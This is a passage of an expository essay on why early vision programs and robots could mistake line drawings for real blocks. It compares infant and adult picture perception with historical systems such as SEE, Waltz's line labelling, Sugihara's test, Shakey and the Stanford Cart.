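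People also see a cube in some drawings that no cube could produce. Marill, who worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, examined one such drawing, the figure that many people produce when asked to draw a cube, with a perfect square for the front face. If the square is a true image of that face, the face must be parallel to the image plane. The four edges that run back from it must then point towards a single vanishing point, which in Marill's set-up coincides with one corner of the square. One of the edges in the drawing points in the wrong direction altogether.

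Marill presented this as a counterexample to the theory that vision recovers the scene that caused the image. It is also a problem for anyone who defends the robots by pointing to human vision. An exactly matched picture is at least consistent with a block, but Marill's figure is inconsistent with a cube, and viewers still see one. People tolerate bad drawings, which makes them easier to fool in this respect than a program that checks how well its model fits.

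### A boy brought up without picture books

If people have to learn to read drawings as they learn to read words, the comparison with a robot that has had no such lessons would be weak. Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, tested whether one boy needed such lessons. From birth, the adults around him taught him the names of toys and other solid objects. They never named a picture in his hearing and kept pictures away from him as far as they could. He still saw a Japanese print in a room he often passed through, billboards along the roads, and a transfer of babies on his high chair. On six occasions he came across a picture book or glimpsed the label on a jar of baby food.

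The arrangement lasted until he was 19 months old and had begun to look for pictures himself. He caught sight of a horse on a television in the next room and shouted "dog", and he pointed to the high chair and said "baby". The researchers then handed him 21 pictures one at a time and recorded what he said. With one exception, they showed him the line drawings of an object before any photograph of it, so that he couldn't carry the name over from the photograph.

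Two judges who had not been present learned his pronunciation from recordings of him naming the real objects. They then listened to the test recordings and tried to choose, from a list of eight names, the object he was looking at each time. The probability of doing so well by chance was below 0.01, counting only the line drawings that both judges identified correctly.

For the next month the boy could look at picture books freely, but nobody named the pictures for him or responded when he named them. He also got a new toy, an 8-inch cube made of stiff wire. In a second test he immediately called one drawing of the cube "box", which surprised the researchers, and he was unsure about another.

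Hochberg and Brooks conclude only that at least one child could recognise objects in outline drawings without instruction. The child had seen pictures and many patterned surfaces. The result for the cube is weaker than it looks, because by then he had spent a month with picture books and the lines in the drawing stood for actual wires. A drawing of a solid block has lines where the block's surface only changes direction, and Hertzmann notes that studies of untrained viewers don't appear to have tested that case.

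The boy named the objects pictured on the cards, but nothing in the study suggests that he mistook the cards for a real car or shoe. A robot that reaches for a drawing of a block has treated the drawing as a real block.

### Infants who reach for pictures

Babies come closer to mistaking a picture for the real object. *Grasping the Nature of Pictures* (DeLoache, Pierroutsakos and colleagues, 1998) reports four studies in which nine-month-olds touched and felt pictured objects as if they were real, and even tried to pick them up off the page. Babies in the United States and Ivory Coast did the same, so one culture's habits with picture books are unlikely to explain the behaviour.

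The same infants could tell pictures from objects. Given a choice between a real object and a picture of it, they almost always reached for the object, according to Shuwairi, Tran and colleagues (2010) in *Infants' Response to Pictures of Impossible Objects*. They add that infants handle pictures less when the pictures are less realistic, as line drawings are compared with photographs. They think infants explore pictures because they aren't yet sure what pictures are.

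Later researchers questioned whether the babies were trying to pick anything up. In *Picture Perception in Infants* (2005), Yonas, Granrud and colleagues compared how nine-month-olds reached for objects and for flat displays. According to Ziemer and Snyder's summary in *A Picture You Can Handle* (2016), the infants held their hands higher when approaching a real object. They reached at the same height and angle for a photograph of an object as for an abstract pattern.

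In *To Grasp or Not to Grasp*, Ziemer, Plumert and Pick (2012) gave nine-month-olds realistic photographs, coloured outlines, coloured blobs and blank pages. The infants mostly rubbed and patted all of them. They made more grasping movements at the photographs than at anything else, which favours the original claim, but only 24 percent grasped exclusively at the photographs. In a second experiment, the researchers put real objects and photographs under glass so that both felt the same. The infants grasped more at the objects than at the photographs.

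Ziemer and Snyder repeated the experiment under clear plastic with 20 infants aged 7 to 10 months and added images on a tablet. Each infant saw three real toys, three photographs and three tablet images for 30 seconds each. On average, they grasped in 38 percent of the trials with toys, 12 percent with photographs and 7 percent with tablet images. Rubbing was common with all three, at 78, 63 and 68 percent. The sample is small, and a "grasp" here means closing the hand into a fist on the plastic, so the figures don't establish what the infants intended. They do show that the infants treated pictures differently from real toys even though they could feel no difference.

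Shuwairi and colleagues fixed photographs to a table in front of 14 nine-month-olds. One showed an open wooden cube made of bars, and another showed the same cube with one crossing altered so that the bars could not fit together in space. Control pictures showed tree bark, grey patches and a flat pattern of brown lines. Twelve of the 14 infants made more hand movements at the impossible cube than at the possible one, with an average difference of three movements. The two cube pictures differed only at that crossing, so the infants must have worked out something about the solid structure.

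The possible cube, a realistic photograph of an ordinary cube, is the picture that matters for the robots. Shuwairi and colleagues found no reliable difference between how many kinds of hand movement infants made at it and at the control pictures, such as a photograph of bark. Together, the studies show that infants recover three-dimensional structure from pictures well before they understand what a picture is. They give little support to the stronger claim that infants commonly mistake a picture for the object it shows.

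In *Infants' distance perception from linear perspective and texture gradients* (1986), Yonas, Granrud and colleagues showed infants two objects on a surface whose converging lines and shrinking texture made one object look nearer. Seven-month-olds reached more often for the object that only seemed nearer when one eye was covered, but had no preference when both eyes were open. Five-month-olds showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

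Macmillan's *Monocular depth cues* describes a 1978 study in which seven-month-olds wearing an eye patch also reached for the longer side of a trapezium-shaped window. They apparently saw a rectangular window at a slant, with the longer side closer. *Infant Macaque Monkeys Respond to Pictorial Depth* reports the same effect of covering an eye in young pigtailed macaques, so the response probably doesn't depend on exposure to Western pictures. With one eye covered, these infants were somewhat like a robot with one fixed camera, and they acted as if one side of the window were closer when it wasn't.

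### Why adults don't reach

An obvious objection is that adults see a cube in a drawing but hardly ever try to pick it up. If human vision treated drawings as scenes, they would often try. On this view, the robot lacked something that people have, and calling its error a correct reading is too generous.

Gregory answers that a picture has a "double reality". People see it as a pattern of lines on a flat background and also as objects in a different, three-dimensional space. They aren't tempted to touch the objects because the background remains visible and contradicts the depth. In a passage collected in *Quotes from the book The Psychology of Perspective and Renaissance Art*, Michael Kubovy similarly suggests that depth in pictures isn't vivid because pictures carry two incompatible kinds of information.

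Gregory tested the idea by removing the background. He made figures that glowed in the dark, using either wire coated with luminous paint or transparencies lit from behind, and had people look at them with one eye. The figures were the arrows of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with fins pointing outwards looks longer than an equal line with fins pointing inwards. In perspective, the first resembles the inside corner of a room and the second the outside corner of a building. Both look flat on paper, but in the dark viewers generally couldn't distinguish them from real glowing corners and could point out the depth as though the corners were solid.

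Gregory then measured the depth viewers saw. A polarising filter hid the figure from one eye, while a half-reflecting mirror added a small movable light that both eyes could see. Viewers judged the distance of the light using both eyes, so Gregory could move it until it seemed as far away as a chosen part of the figure and record its position. Twenty people took part, with three readings for each setting of the fins. The depth they saw in the dark had a correlation above 0.9 with the size of the illusion the same people experienced when the figures were on an ordinary textured background.

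Gregory concludes that perspective affects how long a line looks even when the viewer can see that the figure is flat. A correlation across fin angles doesn't prove that perspective causes the illusion, but the finding about depth doesn't depend on that claim. Adults who look with one eye and see only a pattern of bright lines report a corner where there is only a flat figure, as Roberts's program did.

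Adults can tell a drawing from a block because they have other evidence about the surface that carries the lines, not because they read the lines better than the robot did. They can also accept both that the picture shows a cube and that it is a sheet of paper. An early hand-eye system could hold only one description, and the arm would have acted on it. Some of the other evidence was in the camera's single image. A drawing on a laboratory table has a border, a white surface and strokes of ink with the same white on either side, and an adult who saw it on the television monitor would probably have recognised a piece of paper.

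## The view that the programs knew too little

An adult takes a white border around some lines as a sign of paper, because the adult knows what paper is and what people do with it. Roberts's program had no such knowledge. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the artificial intelligence group at MIT, thought that most failures of computer vision occurred because the programs contained too little knowledge of the world and couldn't apply what they had where it was needed.

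### One-way stages and the picture frame

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *1968–1969 Progress Report*, called most past attempts at computer analysis of scenes "rather fruitless" and blamed a plan that almost all of them shared, which they called a horizontal system. A program cleaned up the image, sharpened its features, picked out edges and corners, grouped these into objects and then identified the objects. Each stage passed its results to the next, and later stages sent nothing back to earlier ones.

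When a program works in stages, an early decision often depends on facts that only a later stage can supply. A faint line may be the edge of a block or the edge of a shadow, depending on where the lamp is and which objects stand in its light. The line finder has to decide which it is before any program has found an object. If it decides wrongly, every later stage builds on the mistake.

As an extreme but real case, Minsky and Papert ask the reader to imagine a system that analyses a room with no information about "the significance of a picture frame". They don't spell out the result. Suppose the frame holds a painting of a box on a table. The line finder reports the painted edges along with those of the real furniture, the next stage groups them into a box, and the last stage reports a box in the room. Every stage has worked as designed, but the system lacks the fact that lines inside a frame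 depict things that aren't there. Adding this fact to the last stage wouldn't help much, because it is about a whole object, the frame, but has to change how the program treats single lines several stages earlier.

A program that reports a block when it sees a drawing on a table makes the same mistake. On the MIT view, the program needs knowledge about pictures and a way to use that knowledge at every stage.

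### Sending the program back to the image

Minsky and Papert instead proposed a vertical system, which would form a hypothesis about an object from slight evidence and then return to the image to test it.

They had applied this mainly to missing lines. When two faces of a block are almost equally bright, a line finder tends to miss the edge between them. A program that assumes the scene contains flat-faced solids can propose where the edge ought to be, such as running inwards from a dent in the outline or parallel to an edge it has already found. Manuel Blum, a member of the group, showed that for structures made only of rectangular blocks, a program could reconstruct a remarkable number of the inner edges from the outer profile alone. Proposing lines this way yields tens of candidates, where a blind search would consider thousands, so the program can use a very sensitive test at each place.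 Guzman-Arenas notes that such a test can detect the thin, faint highlight along the edge of a cube, which would take far too much computation to look for across the whole picture. Arnold Griffith, a student in the group, had a complete system of this kind working.

Returning to the image might not expose a drawing, though, because a competent drawing of a block has a line wherever a block has a visible edge. A program that guesses "block" and looks for the missing edges will find them and accept the guess. The sensitive test might not help either. Griffith and his colleague Annette Herskovits found that the edges of real blocks mostly combine three effects: a step in brightness, a change in how fast the brightness varies, and a highlight or crack. A stroke of ink has no step, but it looks much like the crack between two blocks. To reject "block", the program needs "ink on paper" as an alternative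 guess with its own tests.

Dunlavey (1975), in *Control, Multiple Description, and Purpose in the Visual Perception of Complex Scenes*, described a program he was developing at MIT that was organised almost entirely around guesses. It viewed a scene through a small movable window. When the first corner appeared, the program assumed a whole block with standard dimensions. As it found more corners, it stretched the block, split it in two or turned it into a wedge. When it ran out of visible corners, it used its model to predict where the remaining ones should be and moved the window there. Dunlavey wanted the program to adjust a wrong guess instead of discarding it, so that no work was wasted. But the input was a list of corners he had coded by hand from a line drawing, so moving the window could only provide more of the same drawing.

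The MIT group recommended vertical systems before it had a complete one running. By its own account, the complete chain of programs it had running at the time of the 1969 report was horizontal. It went from a line finder through SEE to Patrick Winston's program for recognising bricks, wedges and pyramids. Minsky and Papert admitted that they didn't yet have enough experience with vertical systems to discuss them in the abstract.

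### SEE and the evidence of corners

Knowledge of blocks, as opposed to knowledge of pictures, went a long way. SEE grouped regions into solids without any stored models of cubes or wedges. It relied on what the different types of junction usually mean:

- At a fork, SEE linked each pair of the surrounding regions.
- An arrow is usually an outer corner with two visible faces, so SEE linked the regions on either side of its shaft, the middle line.
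- A T produced no link by itself, because it usually marks an overlap. If the stems of two Ts lay on the same straight line, SEE assumed that an object continued behind the one in front and added two links.
- Nearly parallel edges could add a weak link, because rectangular objects are so common.

SEE then merged regions into bodies. It began with each region as its own group and joined any two groups that had at least two strong links between them. When no more groups could merge this way, it joined groups that shared one strong and one weak link. Finally, it attached any single region that had just one link to one group and none to any other. It ignored links to the background. One link was normally not enough to join two groups, so a single accidental link between touching blocks did not merge them.

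For example, in a drawing of a cube with three visible faces, the fork in the middle links all three pairs of faces. Each of the three arrows on the outline links a different pair again. Every pair therefore has two strong links, so SEE groups the faces into one body.

Guzman-Arenas drew some of his scenes without keeping to any particular projection. SEE did not need Roberts's assumption that objects stand on something, and Guzman-Arenas remarks that they could be floating in a transparent fluid of their own density. For the other scenes, he cut blocks from pine, painted them black with white edges and photographed them on a black table in diffuse light. He slightly underexposed high-contrast film so that everything except the edges came out black, and retouched unclear lines in white ink. He and his helpers then laid a transparent millimetre grid over each print and read off the coordinates.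 Although these scenes began with real blocks, the paint, film and ink had turned them into line drawings before SEE received any input.

Guzman-Arenas also tried SEE on optical illusions. He compared this to asking a square-root program for the root of "APPLE". SEE reported three objects in the Penrose triangle, presumably the three bars. It grouped all four regions of a figure he called "Contradictory" into one body, though the figure makes no sense to people as a solid. He defended such answers, arguing that a solid with curved edges and skewed corners could produce the Penrose triangle, and that people call the figure impossible only because they insist on straight edges and right angles. The input programs were supposed to reject drawings that no scene could produce, such as one in which the background borders on itself.

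He also suggested a way to make SEE agree with people. The program would record which rule had produced each link, add statements that two regions belong to different bodies, and search for a grouping that satisfied all the links and statements. If there was none, the drawing would be a human illusion. In "Contradictory", the Ts would require two regions to be separate, while the arrows and forks would require them to be joined.

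Guzman-Arenas sorted illusions into drawings with only an odd interpretation, drawings with several good ones and drawings with none. A plain drawing of a cube has a good interpretation as a solid and belongs to none of these classes, so by this standard a program that reports a solid is not wrong.

Three years later, in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972), Minsky and Papert returned to SEE and listed inflexibility among its faults, because it couldn't offer a second grouping if another program rejected the first. They also listed ignorance: they thought it a virtue that SEE got so far without any knowledge of common shapes, but a fault that it couldn't use such knowledge when it was available.

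### Labelling the lines

SEE's links were rules of thumb. In 1971, David Huffman in the United States and Max Clowes in Britain published a more exact method, line labelling, which classifies each line by what it represents physically. A line can be a convex edge, like the front edge of a box; a concave edge, like the join between a wall and the floor; or a boundary, where a nearer surface hides whatever is behind it. There are four labels in all, because a boundary has two, depending on which side of the line the nearer surface is on.

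With four possible labels for each line, a junction of two lines has 4 × 4 = 16 conceivable labellings and a junction of three lines has 64, but very few of them can occur. The count below assumes that exactly three flat faces meet at every corner of a solid, that there are no shadows or cracks, and that unrelated edges don't happen to line up from the chosen viewpoint.

| Junction | Conceivable | Possible | The possible labellings |
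|---|---|---|---|
| L | 16 | 6 | Two boundaries (2 ways); a boundary and a convex edge (2); a boundary and a concave edge (2) |
| Fork | 64 | 5 | All convex; all concave; one concave edge and two boundaries (3 positions) |
| Arrow | 64 | 3 | Convex shaft with two boundaries; convex shaft with two concave edges; concave shaft with two convex edges |
| T | 64 | 4 | The crossbar is a boundary and the stem has any of the four labels |
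| Total | 208 | 18 | |

Anyone who treats the three positions of the fork's last labelling as one gets 16 instead of 18.

Each line has to have the same label at both ends, and this requirement does most of the work. The usual drawing of a cube looks like a hexagon with a Y inside it. It has nine lines and seven junctions: a fork in the centre, and arrows and Ls alternating around the outline. Suppose the cube hangs in the air, clear of everything else. The labelling then goes as follows:

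1. All six lines of the outline are boundaries, with the cube on the inner side.
2. At each of the three arrows, the two outer lines are boundaries. Only one labelling in the table allows this, and it makes the shaft convex.
3. The three shafts are the three lines of the central fork, so the fork has three convex edges, which the table allows.
4. Each L has two boundaries with the solid inside the angle, which the table also allows.

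The whole drawing therefore has a consistent labelling, and it is the right one for a cube. Three more labellings are consistent if the cube might be touching something. In each of these, the two outline edges that meet at one of the arrows are concave, as they would be if the cube stood on a table or was fixed to a wall on the left or right. Nine lines with four possible labels each can be labelled in 4⁹, or 262,144, ways, and only these four are consistent.

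The method can also reject a drawing. One example is a chevron, a four-sided shape with a point at the top and a notch in the bottom, with a line joining the point to the notch. If the shape stands clear of its background, its outline consists of boundaries. The point is an arrow, so the line has to be convex, but the notch is a fork with two boundaries, so the same line has to be concave. It can't be both, so no solid of the kind assumed can look like this.

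### Shadows and the filtering procedure

*Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* (Waltz, 1972) extended the method to more realistic scenes. Waltz's labels also covered the edges of shadows and recorded whether each region was lit, lay in a shadow or faced away from the light. His program had a dictionary of the permitted labellings for each type of junction. With the added labels, the number of entries for a fork rose from 5 to almost 3,000, before he took the orientation of the regions into account.

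Waltz had planned to search through combinations of these entries, but there were so many that he first wrote a program to thin them out. It gives every junction its full list of entries and removes those ruled out by local evidence, such as the relative brightness of neighbouring regions. It then compares the junctions at the two ends of each line. If an entry at one end gives the line a label that no entry at the other end allows, the program deletes that entry. Each deletion may remove the support for entries at other junctions, so the program repeats the comparisons until nothing changes.

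The cube is a small example of the procedure, using the 18 labellings and no assumption about the background. Each line of the fork is the shaft of an arrow, and a shaft is never a boundary, so the fork loses its three entries that contain boundaries. No L entry with a convex edge fits the neighbouring arrows, because the boundary in such an entry has its nearer surface on the wrong side. The outline therefore can't contain convex edges, which rules out the arrow entry with a concave shaft, since its outer lines are convex. All three shafts must then be convex, and the fork keeps one entry. This settles the inner lines, but each outline edge can still be either a boundary or a concave edge, because the cube could be in the air or touching something.

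Waltz writes that he was "amazed" when the procedure found a single label for every line in the first few scenes he tried. More complicated scenes left a few lines undecided, some of which he couldn't decide himself. The results are good evidence for the MIT view in one respect, since a huge increase in the program's knowledge of edges and shadows didn't leave it with too many possibilities to handle. Each entry it gained also restricts which entries can apply next to it.

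Waltz explains that his program discards the impossible interpretations of a feature rather than trying to pick the most probable one. It therefore has no equivalent of Gregory's "best bet".

### Impossible drawings that pass

Labelling depends on the types of the junctions and hardly at all on their exact positions, so it accepts some drawings that no solid could produce. Minsky and Papert's 1972 report gives the example of a pyramid with its top cut off. Seen from above, a three-sided one looks like a small triangle inside a large one, with three lines joining the corners. On a real solid, the three sloping edges would meet at the missing tip if extended. If one corner of the small triangle is shifted a little, the extended lines no longer meet at a point. The inner corners are still forks and the outer corners are still arrows, so the labels don't change and the drawing is accepted. Marill's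 faulty cube with the square front is accepted as well, because its junctions match those of a correct drawing.

People also accept such drawings at first sight. Minsky and Papert think this is because people compare a drawing with a description of how faces and edges fit together, not with exact measurements. To support this, they describe a conversation with a five-year-old boy who drew them a cube. He said that building one would take six boards, and that he had drawn five and the other was out of sight. When they showed him the drawing that adults prefer, he said it was no good because "Cubes aren't slanted!" They think he drew what he knew about cubes, such as that every face is square and has four neighbours. One conversation can't establish how people see, but it illustrates what they mean by a description.

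Mackworth's program POLY, published in 1973, tightened the test by considering how steeply each face slopes. If the camera is far enough away for its rays to be practically parallel, the depth z of a flat face at the picture point (x, y) is

z = px + qy + c,

where p and q give the slope of the face and c its distance. Where two faces meet, their depths are equal, so

(p₁ − p₂)x + (q₁ − q₂)y + (c₁ − c₂) = 0.

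Two flat faces have the same depth along the edge where they meet, and setting their depths equal gives the equation of that edge's line in the picture. The direction of the drawn line therefore restricts the slopes of the two faces. In the cut-off pyramid, the top and the three sides have two slope numbers each, eight in all. Three of these are free, because adding the same amounts to every face's slopes, or multiplying all the slopes by the same number, doesn't change any direction in the picture. The other five must satisfy six restrictions, one for each edge between two visible faces. They can do so only if the sloping edges, when extended, meet at a point or are parallel. The faulty drawing fails because its sloping edges do neither.

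Checking only the slopes still misses some errors, because the slopes don't include c. For example, a drawing may show two faces meeting along two separate parallel lines. Both lines have the right direction, so the drawing passes the check, but two different planes can meet in only one line.

Kokichi Sugihara's test closes this gap. According to Sugihara, in *Mathematics of Impossible Objects*, a picture represents a scene of flat-faced solids if and only if there is a solution to

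Aw = 0 and Bw > 0.

Here w contains all the unknowns, namely the depth of every corner and the numbers p, q and c for every face. The equations Aw = 0 require each corner to lie on every face it belongs to. The inequalities Bw > 0 express what the labels mean, for instance that one surface is in front of another or that an edge bends towards the viewer.

The cut-off pyramid has six corners, with one unknown each, and four visible faces, with three unknowns each (p, q and c), for a total of 18. Each corner of each face gives one equation. The top has three corners and each of the three sides has four, so there are 15 equations, which leaves three unknowns free. Flat solutions, in which every face has the same p, q and c, always account for three free unknowns, so a faulty drawing has no other solutions. In a correct drawing, one equation follows from the rest, which frees a fourth unknown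 and allows the drawing to represent a solid.

Sugihara calls the test too strict. It rejects a drawing of a cut-off pyramid if any corner is even slightly out of place, and measured corners always are. Guzman-Arenas estimated the error in his own coordinates to be at least about one percent. A test exact enough to reject every impossible drawing would also reject most measured pictures of real cut-off pyramids.

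### No label for ink

All of these methods test only whether a drawing could depict a solid, so they cannot establish that a solid is present. Waltz describes his system's goal as "a plausible scene which could give rise to" the drawing. A correct drawing of a cube passes every test for the same reason an image of a real cube does, and a stricter test would only make the programs better at recognising well-made drawings.

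In Sugihara's test, only the inequalities exclude the flat sheet, on which no surface is in front of another and no edge bends. The inequalities come from the labels, which are based on the assumption that every line is an edge of a solid. The method therefore excludes the flat sheet by assumption, before it examines the picture.

A programmer could add a label for surface marks to Waltz's dictionary. But then every line drawing, including one extracted from an image of real blocks, would have a consistent labelling in which all the lines are marks. Elimination could never remove this reading or show that it was the right one. To choose, a program would need other evidence, such as the border of the paper or the brightness on either side of a line, and knowledge of what that evidence meant. Waltz wrote that, judging by introspection, he felt no great difference between seeing "reality" and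 seeing line drawings. That was a reasonable starting point for studying how people recover shape from lines, but it left out whether the lines came from a real block or a drawing of one, which matters to a robot about to grasp it.

### How much a program would need to know

If the programs failed because they knew too little, someone has to supply the missing knowledge, and it is hard to see where the list would end. A rule that lines inside a frame aren't solid objects would handle a painting on the wall, but it would also make a robot ignore everything it saw through a window, and it wouldn't cover a drawing on a loose sheet of paper on a table. Mirrors, television screens, printed boxes and patterned tablecloths would each need their own rules, most of them with exceptions. Hubert Dreyfus made a related objection as part of a much broader criticism of artificial intelligence.

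The MIT group accepted that the knowledge had to come from somewhere. "Common sense is not magic," Minsky and Papert write in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*. They argued that programmers could write the facts about one area of life once, instead of afresh for every program, as a "micro-world" of statements and procedures that come into action whenever a situation requires them. They thought other laboratories were trying to force all knowledge into a uniform logical form, whereas their own group accepted its diversity and looked for ways to manage it.

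Their example was a program by Terry Winograd, a student in the group, that carried out typed English commands in a world of blocks. When it was told to build a steeple from two cubes and a pyramid, one of the cubes might have other things piled on top. The instructions for steeples didn't cover this, but a general procedure for putting one thing on another checked for a clear space, moved whatever was in the way and found somewhere to put it. Another entry made the program delete the statement that an object's old support was holding it up whenever the object moved. Without such entries, the program would have to recalculate every relation between objects after every move. The proposal gives this as a common reason why systems work on toy problems and fail on real ones.

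By then the group had replaced the term "vertical" with "heterarchical", and the proposal compares programs to specialists in a large organisation. In the old arrangement, each specialist does one part of the job, passes on the result and is finished. In the new one, specialists can consult one another and send a problem back for further study. Minsky and Papert warned that this would become disorderly without agreed background conventions, and they called designing those conventions a central technical problem.

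Winograd's program shows that a body of knowledge can be reusable, but it is weak evidence about seeing because the arm and the blocks were simulated. The program had no camera and started with a correct description of its world, so it never had to determine whether a block was there.

Waltz's dictionary is better evidence, since it grew enormously and remained usable. But it could be complete only because flat faces can meet at a corner in a limited number of ways, which he could work through systematically. There is no such limit on the ways people make, display and position pictures, and the MIT reports don't describe a micro-world for them.

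## The view that one still image is not enough

A robot can find out that a surface is flat by moving its camera, measuring distances or touching it, without knowing anything about pictures. On this view, the early programs went wrong by relying on a single image, and a little extra measurement would have been an easier way to tell a drawing from real blocks than giving the programs facts about frames and paper.

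Some researchers at the time thought that one still image was not enough. In *Computer Vision Theory*, a draft chapter of a Stanford thesis, Baumgart (1973) called parallax "the principal means of depth perception". Parallax is the shift of a point in the image when the camera moves, and nearer points shift more. Baumgart wanted programs to follow a scene through a continuous series of images. He contrasted this "normal vision" with "visual puzzles", and listed the work of Guzman-Arenas and Waltz on perfect line drawings among the puzzles.

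### The parallax test

The block and the sheet of dots gave the camera identical images, but their images differ once the camera moves. The block's corners are at depths 4 and 5, and the sheet faces the lens at depth 2. If the camera slides 0.5 to the right without turning, every point shifts 0.5 to the left relative to the lens, so a point at depth z moves left in the image by 0.5/z.

| Point | Depth | Horizontal position before | Horizontal position after | Shift |
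|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near corner of the block | 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Far corner of the block | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First ink dot | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second ink dot | 2 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

The two dots shift equally, so they are at the same depth. If every point in a drawing shifts by the same amount, the drawing is on a flat sheet facing the camera. Dividing 0.5 by a point's shift also gives its depth, so the program no longer has to assume, as Roberts did, that the object is standing on something.

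A tilted sheet takes more work, because its points are at different depths too. Unless its plane passes through the lens, every point of a flat sheet satisfies Ax + By + Cz = 1, where the numbers A, B and C depend on the sheet's position and tilt. Dividing by z, and writing u = x/z and v = y/z for the position in the image, gives 1/z = Au + Bv + C. If the camera moves sideways by b, the shift of a point is therefore

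b/z = b(Au + Bv + C).

The shift changes at a steady rate across the picture of a flat sheet, however the sheet is tilted. Three points that aren't in a straight line determine A, B and C, and every other point should then shift by the amount the formula predicts. The usual drawing of a cube shows seven corners, leaving four to check. On a real cube, some of those four will fail, because no plane passes through all seven. The program has to use corners from more than one face, since the corners of a single face lie in a plane.

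Comparing the shifts of two points would not be enough to tell a drawing from a block. If a drawing lies on a table 2 units below the camera and runs from depth 4 to depth 5, its near and far edges shift by 0.125 and 0.1, exactly like the corners of the block. Comparing more points reveals even a drawing stretched to look like a block from the camera's first position. The upright edge of a real block at depth 4 shifts by 0.125 at both ends. In the stretched drawing, the top of that edge lies on the table at depth 8 and shifts by only 0.0625, so the line leans in the second picture.

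All of this assumes exact measurements. If the image is 1 unit wide and, like Stanford's, has 333 points across, each step from one point to the next is about 0.003. The shifts of the block's two corners differ by 0.025, or about eight steps, which a program could measure. For a tile 0.1 units deep, the difference is about one step. For the original block moved back to depths 40 and 41, it is a tenth of a step. Since a program has to allow for errors of about a step, it would accept the tile and the distant block as flat. Moving the camera further between pictures increases the shifts, but makes the pictures less alike and the points harder to match.

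The program can measure a shift only if it can find the same point in both pictures. A plain painted face has no distinct points to match, and the edge between two equally bright faces may not show up. Ink strokes on white paper are easy to find, so the test tends to get better data from a drawing than from a block.

### Focus, stereo and range finders

By 1970, laboratories had several ways of measuring distance, including one that needed only a single camera in a fixed position. *Focusing* (Horn, 1968), an MIT memo, described a way to focus a camera automatically that could also measure distance. Light from an object reaches different parts of a wide lens from slightly different directions, so the lens acts like many small cameras side by side. When the focus is wrong, the images from these cameras don't coincide and the picture blurs.

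Horn's program compared the strength of fine detail and coarse variation in a small patch of the picture. It then adjusted the lens until the fine detail was strongest, and the lens setting gave the distance. According to Minsky and Papert, it focused at least as well as a person could by hand. In one trial they describe, camouflage made a cube hard to make out in a photograph, but the program recovered the cube's profile by focusing at a series of points along a line across its middle. A drawing poses the reverse problem, because it seems to show a solid where there is only a flat surface. The same scan across a drawing would have produced a straight profile.

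Tenenbaum's *Accommodation in Computer Vision* (1970) describes a hand-eye system he built at Stanford for toy blocks, in which the computer controlled the camera's settings. It adjusted them to suit five tasks, including finding distances by focus and checking for an edge that the program expected. If a task failed because of a fault in the image, the program could change the settings and take a new image. Under the MIT proposal to return to the image, a program would only re-examine the data it already had.

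Stereo vision uses two pictures taken from different positions, and its main difficulty is deciding which points correspond. Guzman-Arenas had a simple method for blocks. If the camera moves sideways, each point stays at the same height in the picture, so the top and bottom of an object, and of each of its faces, are at the same heights in both views. Two different objects are unlikely to agree on all of these heights by chance. For other camera positions, the method uses matching pairs of lines instead of equal heights. Minsky and Papert thought this would solve most matching problems, even with viewpoints far apart. David Perkins, also at MIT, was developing a program that matched corners and lines by how they connected and searched for the best overall match when there were several candidates. It had to tolerate errors from the line finders that supplied its input.

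Nilsson (1970), in *Research on Intelligent Automata*, explains that Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute's robot, took a picture and a range finder reading before each journey. The vision program followed the lines nearest the bottom of the picture, treating them as the places where walls and objects met the floor. It then used the camera's known height and angle to calculate which area of floor was empty. Because this calculation depended on a single picture, a drawing on the floor would probably have made the calculated area too small.

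A range reading aimed at the drawing could have corrected the mistake. In the stretched drawing example, the top of the drawn edge is twice as far away as the top of the real edge. But a range finder has to point at the right spot. Shakey's program used its range finder mainly to help plan a route, and it had no test for pictures.

### Finding out by touch

Shakey also had wire "cat-whiskers" around its edge. When one touched something, the motors stopped and the program updated its map. To push a box, the robot drove towards it until there was a bump, which a drawing of a box would not have caused. It then overrode the automatic stop and kept going.

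The Edinburgh assembly robot relied on touch even more. Ambler and colleagues report that it recognised the parts by camera, laid them out in standard positions and then fitted them together entirely by feel. The robot could use touch to distinguish parts that looked the same on camera. It completed an assembly about nine times out of ten, taking an hour or two each time. It treated anything it couldn't recognise as a heap of parts. If no part stuck out far enough to grasp, it felt the height of the heap, grabbed halfway up and checked by touch whether it was holding anything. If it wasn't, it tried again at the bottom, and as a last resort it ploughed its hand through the heap.

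These rules suggest that a white paper cut-out with the outline of a known part might have passed for that part under the overhead camera, because the program looked for light parts on a dark table. The hand would then have failed to lift it. The program had a label, "UNLIFTABLE", for recognised objects that it couldn't grasp, and it would next have treated the cut-out as part of a heap. Touch would have revealed that something was wrong, but the program had no description of paper to explain it.

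Touch also has practical drawbacks, because the hand has to reach the object and may move it. Ambler and colleagues note that ploughing through a heap usually disturbed the table so much that the program had to revise most of its records. But a robot that is about to pick something up anyway can use a failed grasp as a test with little extra effort.

### The Stanford Cart

The most thorough early use of parallax was on the Stanford Cart, a mobile robot the size of a card table. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (Moravec, 1980) describes how the Cart measured distance. At each stop, its camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart. The program chose distinctive points in the middle picture and searched for each one in the other eight.

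Nine pictures make 36 pairs, and each pair gives its own estimate of a point's distance. The program represented each estimate as a bell-shaped curve, narrower for pairs taken further apart because those were more accurate. It then added up the curves and took the highest peak. The matching often went wrong, but two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough, because wrong matches tended to disagree with one another. If three were correct, those three pictures and the middle one made six pairs that agreed, while the estimates from the other thirty pairs were scattered.

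According to Moravec, the Cart also kept a model of where the ground was. The points of a drawing on the floor would have been measured at ground level, so the drawing shouldn't have counted as an obstacle.

In his evaluation, Moravec reports three full runs of about 20 metres, two indoors and one outdoors, and two indoor attempts that he stopped because the program had missed an obstacle. The full indoor runs were nearly perfect. Parallax gives the right distance only if the scene stays still between pictures. The Cart needed 10 to 15 minutes for each step of about a metre, and outdoors the shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops. The program tended to track the edges of shadows because of their strong contrast, and their movement caused errors in its estimate of the Cart's position.

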